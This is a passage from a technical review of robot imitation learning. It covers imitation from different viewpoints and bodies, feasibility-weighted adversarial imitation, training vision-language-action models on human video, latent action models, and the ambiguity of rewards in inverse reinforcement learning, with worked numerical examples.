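| Learner, the other half | 1 (down) | 0 (on the carrot) | 0 |

Both agents alternate between their two states, starting in one at random. The side camera shows each agent's knife going steadily up and down, and the front camera shows its fingers going steadily on and off the carrot. A discriminator for either camera can do no better than guess, so the learner has imitated the demonstrator perfectly in both views. Yet the learner brings the knife down on the fingers every time and earns nothing, while the demonstrator earns 1 at every step.

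Klein and colleagues' own counterexample is a single choice between left and right. Left leads to (0, 0) or (1, 1) and right leads to (0, 1) or (1, 0), in each case with equal probability. Only (1, 1) earns a reward. The expert goes left and averages 0.5. A learner that goes right looks the same as the expert in each view but gets 0. Longer recordings wouldn't help in either example, because the learner already matches the expert exactly in each view.

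The two cameras together determine the state, but the learner loses that information by watching from one camera at a time. Two synchronised cameras, like the phones in Sermanet and colleagues' pouring experiment, would show the knife coming down while the fingers are in the way, if one discriminator receives both images. Klein and colleagues identify another safe case, in which the reward is a sum of parts and, for each part, some single view shows every feature it depends on. Here, one camera that shows both the knife and the fingers would be enough. Even then, the learner has to match whole sequences of features, not only their averages.

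An engineer can check this condition only if they know which features the reward combines, though they don't need the formula. Here, they need to know that the knife and the fingers matter together, and to place the camera accordingly.

### Choosing where to watch from

If each viewing costs something, the learner should pick its cameras carefully. For linear rewards with known matrices, Klein and colleagues suggest choosing views that increase the determinant of

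V = λI + Σ A_vᵀA_v

where the sum runs over the views chosen so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With two features and λ = 1, choosing the same single-feature camera twice gives a determinant of 3, and choosing one camera for each feature gives 4. The rule favours views that add something new.

They tested the idea in 100 random grid worlds that had many near-duplicate views and whose dynamics the learner knew. Three strategies for choosing views beat random choice over the first two thirds of the demonstrations. After that, random choice caught up with two of the three strategies.

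When a learner works from images, the matrices are unknown. Klein and colleagues trained discriminators for the views and tried several ways of choosing among the views. They tested these on two tasks, moving a point to a target and controlling a two-jointed arm. In the hardest version of the point task, six of the eight views were blank. Choosing at random gives a blank view 75% of the time, and the strategy that best avoided blank views still gave one 61.4% of the time. Training was unstable, and choosing fewer blank views didn't improve the imitation in proportion.

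One strategy favoured views that looked unlike the others. It did best on the arm task when there was one useful view among five identical useless ones, but worst in an easier version with only one useless view. Klein and colleagues suspect this was because the useless view was now the odd one out, so the learner kept choosing the camera that didn't show the arm.

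## Demonstrations the learner's body cannot repeat

Suppose the kitchen robot has a clear view of the cook and a correct correspondence, so it knows where its knife should be in every frame. It may still be unable to get the knife there in time. If the cook's knife comes down at 0.8 metres per second and the camera records 20 frames per second, the knife moves 4 cm between frames. A robot with a top speed of 0.4 metres per second can reach every position the cook's knife passed through, but it can move its own knife only 2 cm between frames.

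Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, call a transition from s to s′ feasible if the learner has at least one action a for which T(s′ | s, a) > 0. A weak motor, a missing joint or a change in the surroundings can make a transition infeasible. Recording the demonstrator's actions wouldn't help much, because the same action now leads to a different state. For example, Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, found that a policy that made a simulated four-legged ant walk well did badly when they halved the gravity.

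### Matching transitions, states or only the goal

GAIfO rewards the learner for making the demonstrator's transitions, so it is badly suited to a learner that can't make them. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, imagine a demonstrator that crosses a grid along the diagonal and a learner that can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can climb in a staircase and visit every cell the demonstrator visited, but none of its moves will match the demonstrator's. A discriminator that receives pairs of states can therefore identify the learner perfectly, and the staircase earns zero reward, the same as standing still.

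A discriminator that receives single states does better here. If the diagonal has five cells, the staircase has nine. Ignoring discounting, the demonstrator spends 1/5 of its time in each diagonal cell, and the staircase learner spends 1/9. The best discriminator then outputs about 0.36 in the diagonal cells, which gives the staircase learner a reward of 1.03 there. A learner that never leaves the first cell gets an output of 0.83 and a reward of 0.18, so it can increase its reward by moving.

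Gangwani and colleagues saw the same pattern on simulated robots. GAIfO learned nothing useful on a two-legged walker with twice the demonstrator's mass, and it was unstable on a heavier cheetah. A baseline that matches states did better.

But matching states ignores direction, as the walkers on the ring showed. It also fails if the state includes speed, because a robot limited to 0.4 metres per second never visits a state in which the knife moves at 0.8. Gangwani and colleagues credit Zolna and colleagues with a compromise, which is to compare pairs of states separated by random gaps in time. Two staircase moves then add up to one diagonal move, and the comparison still depends on the order of the states.

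Matching only the goal, as XIRL does, places the fewest demands on the learner's body, which is how a gripper could learn from demonstrations by sticks. Burnwal and colleagues describe a less drastic method in which one policy picks a later state from the demonstration as the next target and another policy tries to reach it. Both policies earn a reward when the learner reaches the target, so the first can learn to skip parts of the demonstration that the learner's body can't repeat. However, it may also skip an essential step, such as picking up the pen.

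### Sorting demonstrations by feasibility

With demonstrations from several sources, the learner can concentrate on the ones it is able to follow. Cao and Sadigh score each demonstration by how closely the learner can follow it. For each recorded transition, their inverse dynamics model returns the closest action it can find. An accurate model could instead identify feasible demonstrations by returning "None" for every infeasible transition, but they decided against this test because it would treat a nearly feasible demonstration the same as one that is far from feasible. The learner starts where the demonstration starts and carries out the inferred actions. The further the learner drifts from the recorded states, the lower the demonstration's score. Cao and Sadigh multiply this score by another that depends on the demonstration's return, so somebody has to supply a measure of how good each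 demonstration was.

*Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that follows the demonstrations as closely as the learner's body allows, then scores each demonstration by how far the policy's path remains from it. This avoids the need for an inverse dynamics model, which is hard to learn accurately. In the paper's main example, a seven-jointed arm puts a book on a shelf, reaching either around a stack of other books or over it. An arm with only three working joints can't reach around the stack, and may hit the books if it tries to follow that path closely.

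The score did better than one based on an inverse dynamics model on the bookshelf task, but in two of four simulated tasks the difference could have been chance. A rival method that followed the recorded states more strictly than GAIL did worse than GAIL, probably because most of the demonstrations came from agents with very different dynamics.

Another approach replaces the demonstrator with a stand-in that has the learner's body. Gangwani and Peng had the learner imitate its own five attempts that came closest to the demonstrated states. Gangwani and colleagues later had the learner imitate an "advisor", a policy trained to pick, for each of the demonstrator's states, the action whose result comes closest to the demonstrator's next state. On the heavy walker, this raised the learner's return to half of the demonstrator's. But neither this method nor the competing methods made much progress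 with an ant in half gravity or a humanoid with twice the mass.

### Using the robot's own experience

The robot also produces evidence of what it can do simply by practising, since every transition it makes is one its body can make. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, built this idea into GAIfO. Their method, EF-GAIfO, needs no model of the robot's dynamics and no separate period of exploration. It repeats five steps:

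1. The robot runs its current policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the discriminator's reward.
2. A reconstruction model trains on the robot's transitions. It compresses each transition z = (s, s′) into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it.
3. The same model tries to rebuild transitions from the demonstrations. It tends to do this badly when they are unlike anything the robot has done.
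4. Each demonstrated transition gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher when the reconstruction error is lower.
5. The discriminator trains on the robot's transitions and the weighted demonstrations.

If each state contains n numbers, and ŝ and ŝ′ are the rebuilt states, the reconstruction error is

e(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ max[ (sᵢ − ŝᵢ)², (s′ᵢ − ŝ′ᵢ)² ]

Taking the larger of the two squared errors means that a transition scores badly if either of its states does. The weight is

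w(z) = (τ_high − e(z)) / (τ_high − τ_low)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The discriminator D then maximises

E_demonstrator[ w(z) log D(z) ] + E_robot[ log(1 − D(z)) ]

Here, D is close to 1 for the demonstrator, the reverse of GAIL's labels, and the robot's reward is −log(1 − D). If a transition is equally common in both datasets and has full weight, the optimal D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. With a weight of 0.1, the optimal D falls to 0.09 and the reward to 0.10.

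Lowering the reward for transitions the robot can't make can help because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A demonstration of an impossible lunge therefore also raises the reward for the nearest thing the robot can do, which may be to lunge and fall over.

The thresholds τ_low and τ_high depend on a percentile of the errors on the demonstrations, and this percentile rises during training. Suppose four demonstrated transitions have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.03, their weights are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the thresholds rise to 0.02 and 0.10 and the errors stay the same, the weights become 1, 1, 0.63 and 0. The robot starts by imitating transitions close to its own experience, and it imitates more of the demonstrations as its experience grows.

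However, a percentile only ranks the demonstrations against each other. If the robot can't repeat any of them, the ones closest to feasible can still get a high weight. The percentile's final value is therefore a guess about how much of the data the robot can use.

### A moving point and a robot dog

Takebayashi and colleagues first tested EF-GAIfO on a simulated point that had to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit. In one version, ten demonstrations kept to the limit and ten followed almost the same path too fast. In the other, the demonstrations took five paths, and the point could follow only two of them. The researchers compared EF-GAIfO with plain GAIfO and with WGAIfO, which also weights demonstrations but was adapted from a method for detecting imperfect ones.

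They then used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper. The robot had to walk to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts. They trained the policy in simulation, and it sent commands for speed, turning, tilt and grip to an existing walking controller.

| Task | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
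| Point, two speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, five paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Simulated Go2, random object position | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Real Go2, all object positions | 75% | 15% | 15% |

The point results come from 20 random seeds per method, with ten episodes each. The reported spread for EF-GAIfO with two speeds is exactly what would result if 18 of the 20 policies always succeeded and two always failed. For GAIfO, the spread fits three policies that always succeeded and 17 that always failed. The evidence for each method is therefore closer to 20 independent trials than to 200, but the difference between 18 successful policies and three is still large.

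On the real Go2, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, and each of the other methods succeeded in six. WGAIfO's policy tended to tilt the robot so far that the gripper hit the ground and couldn't close, while GAIfO's often missed the object. The demonstrators deliberately included difficult motions, so EF-GAIfO's advantage may be smaller with ordinary recordings. The task also involved no difference in viewpoint, because the policy used measurements such as the robot's speed and the object's position.

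### Untried or impossible

The reconstruction model cannot distinguish a motion the robot hasn't tried yet from one it can never do. In the two-speed task, the feasible demonstrations had an average weight of only 0.14 after 100 rounds of training. By round 3,000, their average had risen to 0.92, while the average for the infeasible ones had risen from 0.02 to 0.14.

The point could overcome this problem by learning because each part of a feasible path begins where the previous part ends. Once it had covered the first metre, the second was only slightly unfamiliar. Other skills cannot be learned this gradually. A robot that has never picked up a knife has no experience resembling chopping, so the chopping gets little weight and the robot has little reason to try it. Raising the thresholds far enough would admit the chopping, but could also admit impossible motions with similar errors. Cao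 and colleagues' method tests a demonstration by trying to follow it, which is more direct but requires additional practice.

The weight also doesn't account for most of the robot's surroundings, a limit that Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge. A robot can swing its arm sideways in an empty room but not next to a cupboard, and it can learn little about what is feasible in one setting from its experience in the other.

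Discarding demonstrations also leaves less data to learn from, as Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) point out in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*. Their system instead helps people make better demonstrations. A person demonstrates with a handheld gripper whose handle vibrates when they exceed the robot's speed or pose limits. Afterwards, a colour-coded picture shows which parts of the motion the robot would struggle to follow. To find these parts, the system uses one model to infer the action behind each movement and another to predict where that action would take the robot, then compares the prediction with what the person did. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high as without the feedback.

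### When the demonstrator is the weaker one

A learner can have the opposite problem when its body is more capable than the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator never shows everything the learner could do. The learner may be able to repeat every demonstrated motion, so feasibility weighting has nothing to remove. Cao and colleagues list this case as a limitation of their method.

In the DIFF-IL experiments, Kim and colleagues scored simulated runners by their forward speed. The cheetah scored 4.54 when it learned from a two-legged walker but only 2.32 when it learned from a one-legged hopper. The walker scored 2.84 when it learned from the cheetah and 2.01 from the hopper. They attribute the lower scores to the hopper's limited top speed. That speed should limit the learner's even if the hopper makes no mistakes, because a learner that runs faster than the hopper looks less like it. Some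 of the gap may also come from the difficulty of matching a one-legged body.

A policy that imitates people operating a robot by remote control is similarly limited, because it moves as slowly as they do. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that human operators used only a third to two thirds of the movement that a simulated arm's controller allowed at each step.

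Speeding up the recordings, the obvious remedy, can make them infeasible because the arm could move at most 5 cm per step in any direction. Merging two 2 cm movements gives 4 cm, which is within the limit. Merging three gives 6 cm, but the arm moves only 5 and falls short of the intended position. When Li, Liu and Zhao sped up demonstrations of moving a can, the success rate fell from 92% at normal speed to 87% at 1.5 times that speed, 60% at twice and 1% at three times. They then merged at most two movements at a time, and only when the total stayed within the limit. The success rate was 96%, and successful attempts took 92 steps instead of 110.

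*SAIL* (2025) adjusts the robot's speed as it works, according to how complex the motion is, and reached up to 3.2 times the demonstration speed on real robots. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that learns from faster people how quickly to move along a given path, then retimes slower demonstrations to match. A controller slows the robot wherever the human pace would exceed the robot's limits. On a real robot, this cut the time to stack cups from 6.02 seconds to 3.50, with 29 successes in 30 trials. Training on only the fastest quarter of the demonstrations gave nine successes in 30, perhaps because so little data remained.

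Retiming keeps the demonstrated path, so it couldn't turn the hopper's hops into a gallop. It also depends on the engineer's judgement that faster is better, since a slow demonstration doesn't show that.

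## Training robots on human video

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's next movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it by behavioural cloning on demonstrations from people operating a robot remotely.

Developers want to replace some of these expensive demonstrations with video of people. Phantom and Masquerade draw a robot over the person before training on the video. Several newer systems skip that step and treat the person as another kind of robot.

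### Recording people as if they were robots

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch et al., 2025) tested this approach with π0.5, a VLA made by Physical Intelligence. People wore one camera on the head and one on each wrist to mimic the robot's own cameras. They repeated each task many times, kept their hands in view, and recorded a total of 14 hours of video for four tasks.

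The recordings contain no motor commands, so the researchers estimated them:

1. Software reconstructed how the head camera moved through the room and where 17 points on each hand were.
2. It combined points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger into one position and orientation per hand, which played the part of a robot's gripper.
3. The hand's movement over the next few moments became the action for the current image. The head's movement stood in for the movement of the robot's wheeled base.

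The human recordings left out the opening and closing of the gripper, because it is hard to judge from video how open a hand is while it holds something, so the model had to learn that from robots. Training mixed the human recordings half and half with robot demonstrations of the most similar task available.

In each test, the robot had to deal with something that only the human recordings covered.

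| Task | What only the people showed | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the last two give the share of objects or eggs that ended up in the right place. In the egg task, the robot already knew how to put eggs in cartons but chose between the two cartons more or less at random. It learned the sorting rule from the human recordings.

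These gains depended on what the model had already learned from robots. Human recordings didn't help a model with no robot pre-training, or one pre-trained on a quarter of the available variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, they didn't help even at half the variety, and may have done harm. Clear gains appeared at three quarters of the variety, and they grew when pre-training also included other types of robot.

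Kareer and colleagues also plotted the model's internal features. Human and robot data formed separate groups when the model had little pre-training, but overlapped when its pre-training was diverse. Stadie and colleagues had used gradient reversal to force such an overlap, but here it appeared even though the loss had no term to produce it.

This is a much easier problem than the one Stadie and colleagues posed. Before learning starts, the head and wrist cameras narrow the viewpoint gap, and hand tracking estimates the missing actions. The robot also has its own demonstrations of a similar task. A video of a cook filmed from across the counter has none of these advantages.

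A difference in bodies can by itself make a policy fail. *UniLatent* (2026) found that policies trained on one simulated robot arm succeeded in 80% to 97% of attempts on that arm, but in only 0% to 5% on two other arms with the same camera, tasks and movement commands. All three arms had seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Training a vision network on about 110,000 pairs of rendered images, each pair showing two robots with their grippers in the same pose, raised average success on the new arms to 76%.

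Recordings of people can sometimes replace demonstrations from the robot being trained. Kareer and colleagues found them nearly as useful as a similar amount of that robot's data on the egg and dresser tasks. On the table task, they were clearly less useful and helped about as much as demonstrations from a different robot arm.

### People who are just cooking

People who record demonstrations for a robot tend to move in ways that suit the robot. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash et al., 2026) instead used 532 videos of people cooking normally, with 28 hours of usable hand movement. Each person wore a head camera, and four or five other cameras filmed from around the room so the researchers could locate the hands accurately. They trained a robot arm on six tasks, including stacking and pouring, and tested it with new objects and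 backgrounds.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

On average, 250 robot demonstrations plus the videos worked as well as 500 demonstrations alone, though each success rate has a margin of error of 8 to 15 points. The robot seems to have learned how to move from the videos, as well as what objects look like. On five of the six tasks, the robot trained without the videos reached the right object but then failed by a few centimetres, and adding the videos corrected many of these errors. The evidence for pouring, the most complex task, was inconclusive.

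Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed their method. The next table shows average success with 150 robot demonstrations per task.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.5% |
| Hand positions estimated from the head camera alone | 24.7% |
| 145 hours of laboratory recordings instead of the cooking videos | 19.4% |
| The same action layers for people and robots | 17.5% |
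| Extra training to make human and robot features similar | 16.6% |
| Each image reduced to a single list of numbers | 14.7% |
| No human video | 12.0% |

Most online videos come from one camera, so the second row is closest to the data they would provide. The software misplaced each hand joint by 18.6 cm on average, but by only 1.6 cm after correction for the hand's overall position, rotation and size. Most of the error was therefore in those three properties rather than in the hand's shape.

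Objects also need to appear at a similar size in the human and robot images. In a test with a spatula, the success rate was 25.0% when the human and robot cameras were severely mismatched, compared with 26.2% when training used only robot data. Matching the sizes raised the success rate to roughly twice the robot-only rate.

The results on shared layers seem to conflict with those of Kareer and colleagues (2025), who trained one network on people and robots in exactly the same way. Shared layers have to produce the same movement whenever they receive the same features. That works if the person picks up a carrot as the robot would, but not if the person scoops up three at once. The conflict could arise because the people in the 2025 study repeated the robot's kind of task on request, unlike those in the cooking study, or because the cooking study lacked the large-scale robot pre-training that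 made the 2025 method work.

### More video, or better-chosen video

Collections of head-camera video have grown to thousands of hours, and *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the extra hours. It kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. It tested both a VLA and a world-action model, which predicts future video frames as well as actions.

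With all of the data, the VLA's error in predicting where a real robot's wrists would move was 20.2% lower, and the world-action model's was 18.8% lower. Neither model improved consistently at predicting wrist rotation or fingertip positions. A hundred times more video might help the kitchen robot bring the knife to the carrot, but not hold the knife or angle the blade. Yuan and colleagues suggest that hand tracking is too inaccurate to capture small movements, and that human hands and robots need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

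They then trained the models further on a simulated kitchen robot. Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the VLA and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Each increase amounts to only 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts, so either could be chance, although the two models improved by similar amounts.

Choosing the right videos may matter more. In *SiMDex*, Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) search 32 million short samples of human activity for ones similar to each robot demonstration. They first look for samples with a similar written instruction and starting hand shape, then rank them by how closely the next 30 steps of movement match. Training on the best matches, less than 5% of the collection, gave a 61.7% success rate on three tasks with robot hands, compared with 47.7% for the same amount of randomly chosen human data.

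Because the search starts from robot demonstrations, it mostly finds more examples of what the robot has already seen. It might miss something like the egg-sorting rule, which wasn't in any robot demonstration.

### Learning a code for each change

Hand tracking commits the engineer to a particular definition of an action. Latent action models instead infer a compact code for whatever changed between two frames. They learn to predict which codes the demonstrator would use, and later learn which motor command corresponds to each code.

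An early version came from Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*. Suppose a walker on a line moves one step left or right at a time, and the recording shows only its positions. Their method, ILPO, starts with two meaningless codes. For each code z, a network G predicts the change in position, Δ = s′ − s, and training minimises

L = min over z of ‖Δ − G(s, z)‖²

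For each transition, the training loss includes only the code with the best prediction, so one code comes to predict +1 and the other −1. If the loss included both predictions, both codes would predict the average change, which is zero when left and right steps are equally common. ILPO also learns a latent policy, π(z | s), which gives the probability that the demonstrator's next step from state s matches code z.

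The learner now knows that the demonstrator goes right, but not which of its own buttons moves it right. It presses some buttons, sees which code best predicts each result, and learns a mapping from codes to buttons. The mapping also depends on the state, because the same button can have a different visible effect if, say, the agent is upside down.

Unlike Behavioural Cloning from Observation, ILPO does most of its learning from the recording. It needs practice only to match the action codes it inferred from the recording to the learner's real actions. On simple control tasks, it performed as well as the expert after a few steps of practice, and better than the earlier method. But the recordings showed the learner's own body, and the method assumes a fixed list of actions with predictable effects.

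Newer models infer the code with a second network:

z = I(oₜ, oₜ₊ₖ)

ôₜ₊ₖ = F(oₜ, z)

Network I receives two frames, k steps apart, and produces a code. Network F receives the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. The code has to be small, or network I could copy the whole later frame into it. A policy then learns to predict codes from video, and a smaller set of robot demonstrations is used to map the codes to motor commands.

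A robot can learn from human video this way if a hand and a gripper get the same code for the same movement, but the two equations don't guarantee this.

### When the code records the background

Training penalises the network F for every error in the predicted frame, whatever caused the change. If the camera shakes and alters 80% of the pixels while the knife alters 2%, recording the shake in the code reduces the error far more than recording the knife's motion. Making the code smaller doesn't help, because it limits how much the code can hold, but not which changes it records.

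In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner (2026) deals with this by having F predict only the agent's pixels, which an off-the-shelf segmentation model finds. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) instead describes a method that splits each change into several factors, so that camera motion and the agent's motion don't have to share one code.

*Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem using simulated walkers and runners with real videos playing behind them. They froze either the agent or the background and recorded how much the code changed. They also checked whether each model, given an image of an agent, could find a similar pose against a different background.

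| Method | What the code helps to predict | Response due to background motion | Similar pose found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | All pixels | 76% | 18% |
| LAOM | Learned features of the image | 40% | 40% |
| MaskLAM (Fechner) | The agent's pixels | 19% | 49% |
| Agent-State LAM (Xie and colleagues) | A short summary of the agent's state | 9% | 63% |

Masking removes most of the background but keeps the agent's colours, which are irrelevant to its movement. Xie and colleagues instead compress each frame into a short summary, trained so that it can be matched to its own frame among neighbouring frames from the same video. The wall and the robot's paint look the same in all of these frames, so they don't help with the matching, but the robot's pose does. Sermanet and colleagues used a similar comparison between nearby moments in their pouring experiment. As with Franzmeyer and colleagues' method,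 the summary could still include a moving clock.

Better codes led to better control when only 32 trajectories had recorded actions. The hopper's normalised return rose from 0.11 with LAOM to 0.37. For the humanoid, the hardest body to control, the return rose only from 0.03 to 0.06.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) is more encouraging about ordinary video. It presents selected examples, not measurements, in which codes taken from one video make a person in another video move in the same way, and nothing from the first background carries over. The examples also show that the codes depend on location, because a person in the second video starts to move only when the original movement reaches the same part of the image. If codes work this way, moving the camera could give the same action a different code.

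### A second camera for depth

A single camera doesn't show movement towards or away from it well. Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, inferred each code from two synchronised cameras. Each code has eight numbers and covers a quarter of a second. The robot's policy doesn't need the extra camera once the codes have been inferred.

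They tested the codes by training a small network to predict the robot's actual movements from them. The share of variation the network explained rose from 0.54 with one camera to 0.63 with two. For movement along the first camera's line of sight, the share rose from 0.62 to 0.83. Starting from a model trained on 970,000 single-camera recordings didn't recover the missing information about movement in that direction.

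In a simulated experiment, researchers gave the target robot no demonstrations with recorded actions for eight held-out tasks. Its success rate on those tasks was near zero without video and 48.6% with videos of other robot arms, not people, doing them. The researchers made the videos by replaying the same demonstrations on the other arms, so little differed apart from the robot's body.

The same method helped less when the videos showed human hands and the robot was real. With 50 human demonstrations of each of six tasks and no robot demonstrations of those tasks, average success rose from 6% to 26%. With five robot demonstrations per task, it rose from 23% to 42%. Training also used 600 robot demonstrations of other tasks to connect the codes with the robot's motors.

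The videos mainly taught the robot where to go. The share of attempts that followed a wrong plan, such as closing the gripper far from the object, fell from 52% to 23%, and about half of the remaining failures were missed grips. Success averaged 51% on tasks with a new place to put something, 34% with new objects and 16% with new movements. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found with hand tracking that extra video improved the path of the wrist but not the fingers.

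On the real robot, the second camera raised average success from 21% to 46%, but online video rarely has one.

### Watching one video, then acting

Co-training and latent actions both use human video during training. A video-conditioned policy also takes a human video as input when it is given a new task. For example, a cook could chop one carrot in front of the robot, and the robot would then try to do the same without further training.

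In *SeeTraceAct*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a policy that takes a demonstration video, the robot's current camera images and a written instruction. They found that earlier policies of this kind often missed small targets, such as the button on a coffee machine, so they trained the new policy to also predict the path of the robot's gripper across the robot's camera images. The policy also predicts whether the gripper will be in view at each point, because a gripper outside the frame has no sensible image position. The researchers remove the part that predicts the path after training.

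Researchers trained a real robot arm on four tasks, using 150 pairs of recordings for each. In each pair, one recording showed a person doing the task and the other showed the robot doing it under remote control from the same starting arrangement. The robot then received one human video, made in a closely matched scene, for each of six new tasks, such as pressing a button or closing a kettle lid. It succeeded in 42.8% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method.

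It's not clear how much of this success came from watching the person. The robot also had written instructions such as "Press the pink button", and the real-world comparison didn't include a policy without a video. A simulated version of the comparison included one, with a humanoid demonstrating and a robot arm learning.

| Policy | Success on new simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| No video | 8.5% |
| No video, with path prediction | 9.0% |
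| Video, without path prediction | 9.3% |
| Video, predicting the demonstrator's path | 8.7% |
| Video, predicting the robot's own path | 11.2% |

Adding the video to a policy that already predicted paths raised success by 2.2 points. The fourth row suggests that, besides following the demonstrator's hand, the policy has to translate the hand's movement into movement of its own gripper.

This approach is closer to third-person imitation than co-training is, because the robot has to interpret another body's actions without recorded commands. But it learns this from matched pairs of human and robot recordings. An engineer would have to collect many of these pairs before a cook could teach the robot a new dish with a single video.

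### Moving the robot's own camera

Even a robot trained only on its own demonstrations can fail when someone moves its camera. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a policy at a time to find out what prevents such failures. In their main task, a simulated arm opened a cabinet using two cameras over its shoulder and a third on its wrist. They trained and tested each version with fixed cameras, then with the two shoulder cameras in random positions.

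A vision network divides each image into small patches. Most policies label a patch by its row and column, but a carrot that appears in row 3 with one camera may appear in row 9 with another. The researchers instead labelled each patch with its position relative to the robot's base:

p_robot = R p_camera + t

p_camera is the patch's position measured from the camera, and R and t are the camera's rotation and position relative to the robot. A carrot 40 cm in front of the robot's base gets the same label from every camera. The gripper and the planned movements get the same kind of label, so the policy can compare them directly.

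The scores show how far each policy opened the cabinet, as a percentage of how far the expert did.

| Policy | Fixed cameras | Random cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.1 | 64.4 |
| Patches labelled by row and column | 59.1 | 39.5 |
| All patches reduced to one summary | 60.0 | 35.1 |
| Older, simpler vision network | 67.2 | 60.9 |
| Camera position supplied as an extra input | 63.6 | 39.5 |

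The choice of vision network made little difference. Reducing the image to one summary made performance much worse, as it had in the cooking-video study. Giving the policy the camera's position worked much less well than giving it the position of what the camera saw, perhaps because the policy then had to work out the geometry itself.

The full method still scored 51.4 with cameras at steeper and more oblique angles than any in training. A version trained in simulation opened a real microwave door with three different pairs of cameras and did better than two other ways of using camera information.

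Unlike gradient reversal, this method measures the viewpoint and corrects for it. That requires a depth estimate for each patch and the exact position of every camera relative to the robot, both in training and in use. Performance fell as the researchers added errors to the depth measurements. The demonstrations came from the robot itself and included its recorded actions. A cooking video has no depth measurements and no robot base to measure from, so software would have to estimate the depth and an engineer would have to choose a position for the base in the kitchen.

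## What a demonstration leaves unsaid about the goal

Suppose the kitchen robot has overcome every difference in viewpoint and body, and knows what the cook would do in every situation. It can copy the cook as long as their situations match. When their situations differ, because the robot's tools work differently or the cook made a mistake, the robot needs to know what the cook was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work this out by looking for a reward function under which the cook's behaviour is optimal.

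### Many rewards for one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and finds that the size of this set is a central difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward makes every policy optimal. The paper suggests picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but it is not evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

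The ambiguity does harm when the learner's options differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose the cook's kitchen has an extractor fan and a button that toggles it on and off. The cook wants the fan running, so the true reward is 1 for every step that starts with the fan on. The cook presses the button only when the fan is off. With γ = 0.9, a running fan is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 under this policy, and a stopped fan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If we use these values as the potential Φ in a shaping bonus, we get a second reward function with the same optimal policy.

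| Fan | Action | True reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Press | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Off | Leave | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| On | Press | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9 |
| On | Leave | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |

The second reward just penalises anything the cook wouldn't have done. No recording from this kitchen can distinguish it from the true one.

The robot's kitchen has a different fan, which runs for one step after each press and then stops, so the robot has to press at every step to keep it running. If the fan is off at the start, doing this earns 9 under the true reward but −8.1 under the second. Pressing only when the fan is off, as the cook does, earns 0 under the second reward, which is the maximum. A robot trained on the second reward would therefore leave the fan off half the time.

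A recording of the cook using the new fan would clarify the goal, but the robot may be the first to use it. The standard technique of maximum entropy doesn't clarify the goal. Burnwal and colleagues explain that it addresses a separate ambiguity. Many policies can fit the same recordings, and the technique chooses the most random one that fits.

### A reward that survives changed dynamics

The second reward failed because it attaches a value to each action, and that value depends on where the action led in the first kitchen. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a reward for states alone. Their method, AIRL, trains a discriminator and a policy in turn, as GAIL does, but gives the discriminator a particular form:

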